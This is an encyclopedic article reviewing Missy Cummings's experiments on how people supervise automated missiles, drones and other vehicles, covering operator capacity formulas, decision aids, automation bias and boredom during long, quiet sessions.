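# Missy Cummings's research on human supervisory control at MIT and Duke

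## What supervisory control is, and the questions the program began with

Missy Cummings is an American engineer and former Navy pilot who has spent more than twenty years studying people who supervise highly automated machines. In her laboratories at MIT and then Duke University, volunteers used simulators to supervise missiles, drones and other vehicles that mostly steered themselves. Her early experiments measured how many vehicles one person can manage. She later studied what happens to people when automation leaves them almost nothing to do. Her work also expanded from military drones to cars, trains and dispatch centres.

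In human supervisory control, a person monitors an automated system and gives it occasional commands instead of controlling it continuously. Cummings takes the concept from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. A control-room operator at an industrial plant, for example, spends most of a shift watching displays. Occasionally she decides that the fluid level in a tank should be higher and enters a command, and the automation raises it. In *Paying Attention to the Man behind the Curtain*, Cummings and Thornburg describe power plant supervisors this way and call them "on the loop" rather than "in the loop" because they act on the plant only through the automation. A drone operator whose aircraft flies on autopilot has a similar role. He picks a new waypoint, the autopilot flies there, and he checks that the aircraft is going where he intended. Between commands he has attention to spare, perhaps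 enough for a second aircraft.

Cummings served as a naval officer and pilot from 1988 to 1999 and was one of the Navy's first female fighter pilots. She earned her doctorate in systems engineering at the University of Virginia in 2004, with a thesis on decision support for new kinds of military command. She then led the Humans and Automation Laboratory at MIT and later the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke. From 2021 to 2023 she was a safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, and she now directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University.

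Much of the early money came from Boeing's Phantom Works division and the Office of Naval Research, which were interested partly because of staffing. Cummings, Marquez and Visser (2007) explain in *Shadow TUAV Single Operator Consolidation* that the Army's Shadow drone needed one person to fly it and another to run its payload. They thought one person could do both jobs with better displays and more automation. The military wanted to go further and have one operator supervise several aircraft, and a 2005 Pentagon roadmap called for research into the conditions under which it could allow this. Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) took up that request in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, and they begin by describing what controlling even one drone involves.

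### The nested loops

The control loops are nested. The innermost loop is flying the aircraft, keeping it stable and airborne from moment to moment within aerodynamic limits. The next loop is navigation, which means following waypoints, reaching targets on time and avoiding threat areas and no-fly zones. The outermost loop is managing the mission and payload, where an operator monitors the sensor data and decides how to respond. The operator also monitors the health of the aircraft's systems alongside these loops. A busy operator checks it only occasionally, and it is the first task to be neglected.

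When an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. This is partly physical, since a stalled drone cannot keep to its route and a drone off its route cannot photograph its target. The operator's limited attention is the other reason, and it bears more directly on how many vehicles a person can handle. Flying by hand takes up most of that attention, leaving only the remainder for navigation and the mission. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues attribute numerous Predator drone crashes to operators who ran out of attention or focused on the wrong loop, though they do not analyze any single crash.

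One person can therefore run several drones only if the machine does all the flying. In every multi-vehicle study that the 2007 paper reviewed, the experimenters had already automated the innermost loop, without discussing the choice. The technology was available on all drones by then, but the paper argued that culture stood in the way, since some organisations still insisted that a human "fly" the aircraft. The paper left the outermost loop largely to people, arguing that mission decisions take judgment and experience that automation at the time generally could not supply.

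### How much the machine decides

A designer has to choose how much of each decision to hand over to the computer. To describe this choice, Cummings used a ten-step scale from Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlling undersea machines.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options (2), a few of them (3) or a single suggestion (4) |
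| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves: **management by consent** |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time: **management by exception** |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or when it chooses (9) |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

One drone can have several levels of automation at once, for example 10 for flying, 5 for navigation and 2 for choosing targets. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell criticize earlier experiments for assigning a single level to a whole system, which makes it hard to tell which part of the automation helped.

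The choice between levels 5 and 6 mattered most to the program, because both have an obvious drawback. Under level 5, management by consent, nothing happens until the operator approves it, and with several vehicles the approvals pile up. Level 6, management by exception, doesn't require approval, but the operator may then stop checking. The evidence around 2004 did not settle which was better. According to Cummings and Mitchell, one experiment by Ruff and colleagues with up to four simulated drones had favoured consent, and a follow-up had found no difference.

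To compare such designs, the researchers had to define good and bad operator states, and three concepts recur in nearly all of Cummings's experiments.

Cummings uses the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three parts: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. An operator might notice that a missile is low on fuel, realise that it can no longer reach a distant target, and foresee that the target will go unstruck unless another missile takes over. Both overload and boredom reduce this awareness.

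Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues see it in the Iraq war, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The Patriot system was operating under management by exception, which gave its crews about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, and they did not. But the case is not clear evidence of bias, because the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews admitted that they lacked training on a very complex system. Well-informed crews might have acted differently.

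Utilization is the share of operating time that the operator spends busy with a task, so someone busy for 21 minutes of a 30-minute session has a utilization of 70%. Researchers use it as a stand-in for workload, the effort a person spends or feels, which is harder to observe.

### The Tomahawk experiments

All three concepts figure in Cummings's work with Stephanie Guerlain of the University of Virginia on the Tactical Tomahawk, a new version of the Navy's cruise missile. The Navy could not change an older Tomahawk's course after launch. The new missile would accept a new target in flight or circle until a target appeared. The Navy expected strikes with as many as 128 missiles, and somebody would have to monitor and redirect them. Because the job was new, designers had no experienced operators to study.

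In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain first drew the job as a chain of steps, from the alert about a new target, through finding suitable missiles and choosing one, to issuing the command. Then they asked what an operator would no longer know if a machine took over a given step. Finding the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead is laborious and follows fixed rules, so a computer can do it without loss. But choosing the best of those missiles may depend on information an algorithm would not ordinarily take in, such as an intelligence agency's tip to the operator that a second target will probably appear soon.

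They tested this on paper with sixty-four Virginia undergraduates, each of whom had about an hour and a half of training. The students received a printed grid of missiles and targets and had to circle the best missile for a new target while a classmate timed them. Each student did this once with the bare grid and once with symbols that ranked three candidates as a computer would. For half of the students, the verbal briefing included intelligence that the supposed algorithm had not accounted for, which made its first choice wrong.

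The symbols made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Students whose recommendation was wrong made more errors than those whose recommendation was right. Cummings and Guerlain interpreted this as a sign of automation bias but acknowledged that their test could not establish cause and effect. The students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra fact to weigh, so some of their errors may have come from the problem being harder. The reported comparison does not show how they would have done on the same problem without symbols. Still, as a precaution, the researchers had the computer in the next version find the candidate missiles by itself but not recommend which to use.

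That version was a working simulation on two screens, and 42 US Navy personnel took part. One screen showed missiles and targets on a map. The other showed the grid of candidates and a chat window, because Navy ships already relied on chat to communicate. Each operator supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and had to redirect them as targets emerged, while handling secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, performance fell significantly on three objective measures, and situation awareness also fell. Studies of air traffic controllers had found a similar decline when the number of aircraft rose from 10 or 11 to 17.

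The figure of twelve missiles per operator comes from this experiment. It tested only three loads, so it places the limit somewhere between 12 and 16. The missiles were also unusually easy to supervise because they flew and navigated by themselves. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues note that a fast one-way weapon leaves little time or fuel for human involvement beyond setting its goal. The figure therefore doesn't apply to drones that loiter, observe and return.

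Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, ran a similar test on 42 Virginia students, again with 8, 12 and 16 missiles. They confirmed that the grid was useful but could not verify the earlier estimates of how many missiles a person could handle. This may be because they tested students instead of sailors, but the capacity figure still rests on one experiment.

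The Navy experiment also found that performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. Cummings hoped this threshold would apply more widely than a count of missiles. It could in principle apply to any supervisory job, and planners could use it to estimate how many people a system needs before anyone builds it. There was little evidence for the threshold at this stage. Busy time presumably rose with the number of missiles, so it is hard to say from one such experiment which of the two caused the drop.

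Operators received questions through a chat window, such as how many targets the missiles had already destroyed. The researchers had included the window partly to measure workload, by how long operators took to answer, and situation awareness, by whether they answered correctly. Operators were told throughout training to redirect missiles first and answer chat last, but to the researchers' surprise, many answered the chat first. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, counted operators as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after notice that a missile needed a new target. Chatty operators had lower overall scores, with a correlation of −0.29, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between people. Cummings labelled the analysis exploratory because she had not planned it in advance.

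The same 2004 paper also casts some doubt on the instrument. It reports no significant difference in situation awareness between periods of high and low workload, which seems inconsistent with the drop with 16 missiles. Cummings suggested that the questions were not sensitive enough to detect a change, or that the chat window used to measure awareness was reducing it in some operators. She proposed software that would hold back unimportant messages until the operator was less busy.

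### The agenda at MIT

Cummings took these concerns to the new Humans and Automation Laboratory. The first of its *HAL Reports*, which the group prepared for Boeing, was *Human Supervisory Control Issues in Network Centric Warfare* (2004), by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan. Network-centric warfare was the Pentagon's plan to link its forces so that they could all share information, and the three expected it to overwhelm operators with data. They named eight problems that needed research. Four came directly from the Tomahawk work: the right level of automation, information overload, biases in decision-making, and how people divide their attention among competing tasks. The other four were when automation should adapt itself to the operator's state, how teams make decisions when authority no longer runs down a single chain of command, how to measure the complexity of what an operator sees,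 and how a computer might monitor the operator for signs of trouble.

In 2004 the laboratory and its sponsors worried about operators having too much to do, and the eight do not include boredom. The laboratory's first drone experiments gave each person four aircraft and a schedule that kept changing.

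## 2005 to 2008: how many vehicles can one operator supervise?

An experiment in which everyone supervises four aircraft shows how well people manage four. Estimating how many they could manage takes a formula, and robotics researchers already had one. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to calculate fan-out, the number of identical robots that one person can control effectively:

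FO = NT/IT + 1

NT is neglect time, the average time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IT is interaction time, the time the operator needs to restore it to that level. In a hypothetical case where a drone runs acceptably for 300 seconds after each intervention and an intervention takes 60 seconds, the operator can attend to five other drones before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is 300/60 + 1 = 6.

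This is a best case. The operator would be busy every second, far above the 70% utilization at which performance had dropped in the Tomahawk experiment. She would also have to turn to each drone at the exact moment it needed her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, argued that this rarely happens, and they added wait time (WT) to the formula:

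FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A drone waits in a queue when the operator is busy with another one, because people can work through only one complex problem at a time. It also waits when the operator has not noticed that it needs help. WT is the sum of these two delays. A drone also waits while the operator thinks about its problem, but Cummings and Mitchell counted that as part of interaction time. In the invented example, 20 seconds of queueing and 70 seconds of unnoticed waiting stretch each 60-second intervention to 150 seconds, and the fan-out falls to 300/150 + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell still meant the result as an upper limit, not the exact number a person could control.

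### The MAUVE experiment

The laboratory built a simulation called MAUVE, the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment, to measure these waits. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gave the first full account of the experiment, and two later papers by Cummings and Mitchell used the same data.

Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The researchers sought people with military, piloting or drone experience and trained everyone for 90 to 120 minutes. The drones flew themselves along planned routes to 19 targets. At each target, the operator normally had a 30-second window to arm and fire the weapon. Operators also had to change the plan when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat area or an order to spare a target. Each person completed two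 half-hour sessions, one with 7 of these events and one with 13, some in bursts of two or three within a minute.

Operators could ask to postpone a strike. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, while one made just before the deadline had no chance.

Each operator had one of four kinds of decision support, with three people in each group. The levels in the table come from Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

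| Aid | Level | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed the schedule as a table of text |
| Passive | 2 | Showed the schedule as a colour-coded timeline of the next 15 minutes |
| Active | 4 | Highlighted busy periods on the timeline, when several drones would need the operator at once, and suggested changes such as postponing a strike |
| Super-active | 6 | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds |

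Drones waited mostly because the operator had not realised that they needed help. In an average session, this loss of situation awareness caused about 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 82 seconds while the operator worked on their problems and 35 seconds in a queue. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it accounted for 63% of waiting in the sessions with 7 replanning events and 72% in those with 13.

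Cummings and Mitchell then put the data from the busier sessions into both formulas. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid. Even with the super-active aid, when operators no longer had to arm and fire weapons, predicted capacity fell by 36%.

Mitchell and colleagues concluded that there will be a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles become, because the operator must stay aware of what is happening. The formula alone does not imply such a limit, since fan-out keeps rising if better automation lengthens neglect time and the waits stay the same. A limit appears only if waits grow fast enough as vehicles are added, and MAUVE could not test that because every operator had four vehicles.

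The measure of unnoticed waiting was also rough, since the researchers could not see what an operator had noticed. They counted a wait as unnoticed if the operator was neither working on the drone nor about to turn to it after finishing with another, so a drone that an operator had knowingly abandoned might count too. Unnoticed waiting was strongly correlated with lower performance scores (−0.89), but the two measures overlap because a missed target earned no points and also added 30 seconds to the waiting time.

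### Why the active aid did worst

With 7 replanning events, operators did about equally well with all four aids. With 13, those using the active aid scored lowest, although it was the only aid designed to warn them of overload.

The main cause was how operators used delay requests. The aid highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead, and operators tried to smooth all of them out while their drones needed immediate attention. Postponing one strike usually changed the drone's arrival times at its later targets, so solving one conflict could create another. The computer's suggestions did not take this into account. Operators often kept requesting the same delay until the last possible moment, when approval was very unlikely. Meanwhile the other drones waited in queues that grew long late in the sessions.

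Operators also misjudged the forecasts. A busy period predicted for the next five minutes was very likely to occur, but one predicted for 10 to 15 minutes ahead was much less likely. Operators knew that distant predictions were less reliable, but the display did not show this. Cummings and Mitchell found that operators allowed for the difference when they had time to think, but under pressure they treated near and distant predictions as equally likely.

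The operators with the plain table of text could not easily see busy periods coming. They requested delays only when they were about to miss a deadline, never to lighten their workload. They still scored about as well as the operators who had the passive timeline.

Overloaded operators reacted in two ways, which Cummings and Mitchell illustrate with one session each. One operator became confused about where to send a drone, gave up on its targets and concentrated on fewer drones. The abandoned drone circled for more than seven minutes and he missed three targets, but two of the other drones stayed close to their best routes. Another operator tried to keep control of all four drones. He took nearly five minutes to realise that one had stopped following its plan, sent another through a threat area and missed six targets.

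Cummings and Mitchell concluded that overloaded operators do better if they concentrate on a few vehicles for a while. This is plausible, and the second operator's results did improve after he gave up on part of the mission. But the operators chose their own strategies, and the one who tried to handle all four vehicles may already have been doing worse.

### How strong the evidence is

With three people per aid, one unusually good or bad operator could shift a group's average considerably. The effect of extra replanning was still clear (p = 0.001), but the overall effect of the aids on performance was marginal (p = 0.076). If the aids made no difference, differences at least that large would occur about 8% of the time, and the researchers had set their threshold at 5%.

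The case against the active aid therefore depends on follow-up comparisons between groups, and the published accounts differ on the results. Cummings and Mitchell write that its score in the busier sessions was significantly lower than the other three. In the earlier report, Mitchell and colleagues found a significant difference only between the active and super-active aids.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker. Chat messages occasionally told operators not to destroy a target after all. Operators with the super-active aid then had to stop it from firing, and sometimes they failed to. This group destroyed more wrong targets than the passive and active groups, so Cummings and Mitchell suggested that its members trusted the computer too much. But there were only eight wrong strikes in the whole experiment, and the difference between the aids was far from statistically significant (p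 = 0.878).

The manual group made the most wrong strikes but fired every weapon themselves, so trust in automatic firing cannot explain their errors. Mitchell and colleagues thought these operators might have been too busy, or might have been scanning the displays so automatically that they missed the change. Operators in the super-active group correctly cancelled an attack in 13 cases. In eight of those cases they did so without using the veto box, usually by removing the target from the plan. This required more steps, and Mitchell and colleagues interpreted it as a sign that the operators understood the situation.

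The super-active group's better situation awareness, which both accounts report, is also uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell base it on answers to questions in the chat window. Mitchell and colleagues had dropped those questions because the answers disagreed with an observer's ratings of the operators, and they attribute the same statistics to the ratings. The ratings drew on missed targets and unnoticed waiting, so they cannot independently confirm the findings about waiting.

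The MAUVE results also seemed to contradict Ruff and colleagues' experiment, which had favoured management by consent. Cummings and Mitchell considered the active aid their closest equivalent to consent, and it produced the worst results. But the active aid gave advice about the schedule, while the super-active aid fired weapons, so comparing them does not show whether it is better to approve an action or to veto it.

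Mitchell and colleagues thought the active aid probably did poorly because of its particular design, which put no limit on how many busy periods it could highlight. They judged that only the passive timeline performed reliably, since each of the other aids had a serious drawback. Cummings and Mitchell were wary of management by exception for releasing weapons, despite the high scores, but thought it might suit reconnaissance.

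### Testing the formula with different numbers

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested whether fan-out formulas could predict an operator's capacity. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze. Any robot still in the maze when time ran out was lost. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a US city on a map, a task that stood in for examining a robot's camera images.

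The number of objects collected stopped rising at six robots. Operators also lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with teams of two or four. Crandall and Cummings therefore put the best team size between four and six, depending on how much losing a robot matters compared with collecting an object.

The original formula's answer depended on the size of the robot team used to collect the data. Operators with two robots tended to micromanage them, which shortened the neglect times. Operators with eight left each robot alone for longer, which raised both the measured neglect time and the predicted fan-out. The formula with wait times gave much more consistent answers, which is a reason to include waiting, but those answers were too low. People controlled more robots than it allowed, which is a serious fault in a formula meant to give an upper limit. None of the four methods that Crandall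 and Cummings tried reliably predicted the observed capacity.

### Comparing studies, and later models

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings and her co-authors also estimated capacity from published experiments. The largest number of vehicles that operators had handled effectively ranged from 1 to 12 across the studies. One person could manage a single drone without help, and two with an autopilot or audible alerts. Capacity clustered at 4 to 5 when automation did part of the navigation and proposed actions for the operator to approve. It reached 8 to 12 only when the machine could do more without approval, as with the Tomahawk missiles.

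The trend makes sense, but the cluster at four to five consists of just three results. Ruff and colleagues had tested no more than four drones, so their result could not have been higher. Another, the figure of five for strike drones, was an estimate. The comparison also covers very different missions, and its authors had to assign the automation levels themselves afterwards. In most of the studies, expert observers decided what counted as acceptable performance.

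Cummings wanted to tie operator capacity to a measure of mission performance. She developed a model that did this with her doctoral student Carl Nehme and with Jacob Crandall, then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, for the 2007 chapter *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs*. The model adds up the costs of a mission, including fuel, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. They searched for low-cost solutions with simulated annealing, a method that tries many random changes and gradually tightens the criterion for keeping them. For the strike mission, the best number was two to four drones per operator, and performance fell markedly beyond about five. These figures depend on the number of targets and the cost assigned to missing one, so a different mission could have a different optimum.

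The psychologist Christopher Wickens had long argued that people can do two tasks at once more easily when the tasks draw on different mental resources, such as sight and hearing. Wickens, Bagnall and colleagues (2011) used this theory in *A Cognitive Model of the Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* to model the workload of one pilot with one drone, as a basis for models with several drones. Cummings and Mitchell's queue instead assumes that an operator can handle only one complex problem at a time.

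*Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) presents a model in which each extra vehicle adds less to the mission until the total starts to fall. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014), from the Naval Research Laboratory, adapts fan-out into a dynamic model for predicting workload.

The fan-out formula also assumes that all the vehicles are alike. Nehme and Cummings (2007) addressed mixed teams in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*.

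The most thorough test of a capacity model from Cummings's group came from Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. They replaced average times with a simulation that has four parts:

- how a vehicle's situation changes while the operator attends to it
- how it changes while the operator ignores it
- how long the operator takes to move on to another vehicle
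- which vehicle the operator chooses

They tested it on 64 people, using a task like the one with the maze. Sixteen of them had no special aids, and the researchers built the simulation from this group's records. They then predicted how the other groups would perform with a tool that suggested cities on the map, with vehicles that chose their own destinations unless the operator objected, or with both. For example, they had measured that the map tool saved about five seconds per search, so they shortened the searches in the records and reran the simulation.

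Twenty-two of the 24 predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the observed results. This is encouraging, but with 16 people per group the intervals were fairly wide, and the researchers had first corrected the predictions for the simulation's known errors. One miss concerned teams of two vehicles that chose their own destinations. The model predicted that operators would lose fewer vehicles than before, but they lost slightly more. Crandall and colleagues suggested that people might have trusted the automation too much, which the model did not represent, but they had no direct evidence. The model also assumed that each vehicle worked independently and that the operator commanded them one at a time.

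## 2009 to 2013: automated planners and bored operators

By about 2009 the laboratory was experimenting with vehicles that divided the work among themselves. Operators, who had managed each drone's schedule in MAUVE, now gave tasks to the network as a whole, and software assigned each task to a vehicle and scheduled it.

The new simulation was called OPS-USERS. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a mission with four vehicles: a drone helicopter, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles search an area for moving targets, track the ones they find and destroy the hostile ones. Each vehicle's onboard planner bids for tasks. Its bid is how much the task would improve the score of that vehicle's plan, and the highest bidder gets the task. The bidding repeats until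 no two vehicles have claimed the same task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the process took less than a second.

The planners were worse at choosing where to search. The computation needed to find a good search path grows exponentially with the path's length, so the planners computed paths only four waypoints ahead and could leave a distant part of the map unsearched. The operator could see the gap and add a search task there, and also had to approve every weapon launch.

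### One planning cycle

When a vehicle finds a target, a window opens, and the operator labels the target hostile, unknown or friendly and gives it a priority, using intelligence from a chat window. If the target is not friendly, the vehicles have to keep returning to it before it moves too far away. The planner computes a new schedule. If the planner predicts that this schedule will do at least 10% better than the current one, a button turns green and flashes.

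Clicking the button opens a screen that compares the two schedules. Each appears as a shape, and the more of the map and the tasks a schedule covers, the more of its shape is coloured. If the proposal leaves out a search the operator wants, she can drag that task into the schedule, and the computer tries to fit it in. If there is too little time or fuel, the task pops back out. Otherwise, a third shape appears, representing her modified schedule. She can accept the computer's proposal, accept her own version or reject both and keep the current schedule. The vehicles then divide the approved tasks among themselves.

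This is a form of management by consent in which the operator can edit the proposal before approving it.

### How often should the planner ask?

OPS-USERS could typically produce a better plan every ten seconds, far more often than anyone could review one. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart studied how the rate of replanning affects operators. Thirty-one people (33 according to a later thesis) each completed three ten-minute sessions. The computer prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, with a different interval in each session and the order varied from person to person.

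Cummings, Clare and Hart found that rapid replanning can cause a high workload and make the whole system perform worse. According to Cummings, How and colleagues, only nine of the 31 operators consistently replanned when the computer prompted them to. These nine still changed about a third of the schedules it proposed, and they performed significantly better than the other 22, who ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own added to their workload and kept the network from working at full capacity.

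Participants decided for themselves whether to follow the prompts, so this result doesn't prove that operators should follow them. The nine played more video games than average, and none had military experience. Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes toward unmanned aircraft. Skill with games or willingness to work with the software could explain part of the difference. To separate these causes, the researchers would have had to randomly assign people to follow the prompts or replan when they liked.

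Cummings, How and colleagues then tested whether the human added anything by comparing the nine operators with one who accepted every proposed plan and never added a search task, over 27 sessions. The nine found more targets at every prompting rate, up to 50% more. They also covered up to 30% more of the map when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but the difference was not significant at 120 seconds. They made no measurable difference to tracking or destroying hostile targets, tasks with clear rules that the software could handle alone.

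This fits the division of labour the designers intended, with people directing the search and computers doing the calculations. But the 50% figure comes from the best-performing group, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, so it does not measure how much a typical operator would add. Some operators who ignored the prompts may have made the network worse.

The laboratory also compared plans made by people with those made by an optimization algorithm for aircraft-carrier decks, where crews move and launch many aircraft in a cramped space. Experienced crews' rules of thumb often beat the algorithm's plans. The crews had developed those rules through long practice, whereas the OPS-USERS participants had about half an hour of training and helped mainly by noticing where the vehicles had not searched.

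### The four-hour experiment

When prompts in the prompting experiment came only every 120 seconds, even the nine operators who followed them replanned more often than that. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis that Cummings supervised, took this as a sign that people find it hard to have too little to do. Hart also cites a study of Predator drone operations in which 92% of pilots reported "moderate" to "total" boredom.

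The idea that too little work is as harmful as too much comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law, a 1908 curve shaped like an upside-down U. The law originally described arousal, but later researchers applied it to workload. The laboratory had evidence that performance dropped above 70% utilization, and Hart set out to test the effects of too little work.

Thirty-nine people took part, but software failures meant that only 30 people's data were usable. These 19 men and 11 women had an average age of 23. Participants worked in groups of three in a mock control room, but each supervised a separate set of four vehicles for four hours. Hart slowed the vehicles to a tenth of their earlier speed, so each took almost an hour to cross the map. There were only four targets to find, and one became detectable each hour. The computer prompted participants for a decision about the schedule every 10, 20 or 30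 minutes, depending on their group.

Each person had a second screen with internet access and could also use a phone, read, eat or talk to the others. Everyone received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card. Cameras recorded the whole session, and the researchers sorted every moment into one of three attention states.

| State | What the participant was doing | Average share of the session |
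|---|---|---|
| **Directed attention** | Watching or using the simulation and doing nothing else | 34% |
| **Divided attention** | Keeping their eyes on the simulation while also eating, stretching, talking or playing a game on the same screen | 22% |
| **Distracted attention** | Paying no attention to the simulation, for example while sleeping, reading, using the second screen or talking with their back turned | 44% |

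Three raters agreed completely on the five videos they all checked. But the coding depends on visible behaviour, so someone who stared at the map while thinking about something else would count as directed.

Participants spent between 7% and 79% of the session distracted. Most of the distraction came from phones, homework, email and books. Directed attention fell during the first three hours and then levelled off.

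*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, the account published by Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues in 2013, adds that reaction times to events in the simulation "generally decreased" over the four hours. Taken literally, this means that people responded faster as their attention declined, perhaps because of practice. But the same sentence links the change to the decline in directed attention, so the researchers may have meant that responses got worse. Hart's analysis doesn't settle the question, because it uses each person's average reaction time for the whole session.

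### People made work for themselves

The mission required participants to be busy for 1.9% of the time on average, but they were busy for 11.4% because they kept adding searches, revising schedules and editing targets without being asked. Hart concluded that people crave at least a moderate workload.

This spoiled the test of the Yerkes–Dodson law. Hart had intended the three prompting intervals to produce three levels of workload, but total busy time was about the same in all three groups (p = 0.935). Hart acknowledges in the thesis that the design could neither confirm nor disconfirm the curve at low workload, yet concludes that the curve does not hold there. That conclusion relies on a comparison with the earlier ten-minute sessions. The four-hour participants had both the best and the worst scores, but they also had fewer targets and much more time to find them.

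Busier participants were better at finding and destroying targets, but their vehicles tracked targets less well, probably because the new commands interrupted the automation. These participants also answered chat questions about the mission less accurately.

Video-game players, who had cooperated better with the planner in the fast-paced sessions, were worse at destroying hostile targets in this one. Hart suggested that this was because they were used to constant stimulation. The finding is tentative, since there were only ten players and at most two hostile targets per person, but it suggests that the best operator for a busy mission may not be the best for a quiet one.

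### Can people manage distraction?

The winner was a 19-year-old student who had no military experience and did not play video games. She spent 75% of the session in directed attention and hardly spoke.

The runner-up spent about two hours debating politics with another participant, but he turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour, and his score was only 1% below the winner's. Whenever he looked away, the woman he was debating turned to a project on her laptop instead of her vehicles, and she was not among the top performers.

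Mastracchio and colleagues concluded from cases like the runner-up's that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. They report that he was distracted for almost a third of the session, and that four of the top five were distracted for more than a third. In Hart's thesis, however, he was distracted for 37% of the time, and only three of the top five exceeded a third. A later paper from the laboratory lists him as 37% directed and 45% distracted, probably because someone swapped Hart's two figures.

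The small number of people behind the conclusion is a bigger problem than the discrepancies. The researchers looked at the highest scorers after the experiment and described what they had done. They did not show that frequent switching went with higher scores across the whole group, and they had not instructed participants to switch. Someone who scored well for another reason, such as a good early search, could have had any pattern of attention.

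The group results also provide little evidence that distraction helps. People with more directed attention tended to score better, although the correlation was modest (0.37) and marginally significant (p = 0.056). Those who did worst at destroying hostile targets were distracted for 56% of the session, compared with 41% for those who did best. The top eight as a whole were distracted for 41% of the time, close to the overall average of 44%. Evidently, people could score well on this task despite being distracted for much of it.

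The MIT News article *Driving drones can be a drag* reported that operators performed better "with a little distraction". The experiment could not have shown this, because every operator had access to the same distractions. Cummings put the question more carefully in the same article, asking whether people can pay enough attention at the right time. She also noted that conscientiousness was common among the top performers, but worried that conscientious people might hesitate when they had to fire a weapon.

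### Alerts to bring attention back

The runner-up had checked his screen regularly, which raised the possibility that automated prompts could help other operators do the same. Mkrtchyan modelled this cyclical switching of attention in *Modeling operator performance in low task load supervisory domains*. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues then tested alerts on nine MIT students. Each student completed two four-hour OPS-USERS sessions on different days, one with alerts and one without. The alerts, a doorbell sound played through wireless headphones, came more often at some times than at others.

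The alerts had no significant effect on performance, and average scores were slightly lower with them. These students needed little prompting. They were distracted only 12% of the time, and some could not understand why the computer was alerting them when they were already using it.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues thought the alerts might still help people who are easily distracted. Their evidence came from the most distracted participant, who tended to pay more attention when the alerts were more frequent. He scored above the group average in the session with alerts and below it in the session without, but his own score was lower with the alerts. The session with alerts was his first, so inexperience may have lowered his score, and two sessions from one person cannot separate the effect of alerts from the effect of practice.

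The study is more informative about how much boredom varies. It used the same simulation and session length as Hart's experiment, yet its participants were distracted about a quarter as much. Most scored low on a questionnaire that measures how easily people get bored, which may partly explain the difference. The 44% figure therefore describes one group in one setting and is not a general rate for supervisory work.

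### The nuclear control room

A study from the same laboratory compared people who were allowed distractions with people who were not, which Hart had not done. In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu had 36 people with no experience of nuclear plants each watch over a simulated reactor for four hours. Half could use the internet, phones and books, and the other half could do nothing unrelated to the task. An alarm went off after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours, and the participant had to find the right written procedure and follow it step by step.

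Fourteen of the 18 people without distractions cleared the alarm, compared with 8 of the 18 who had them (p = 0.046). Those who succeeded took an average of about 41 minutes without distractions and 68 minutes with them, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

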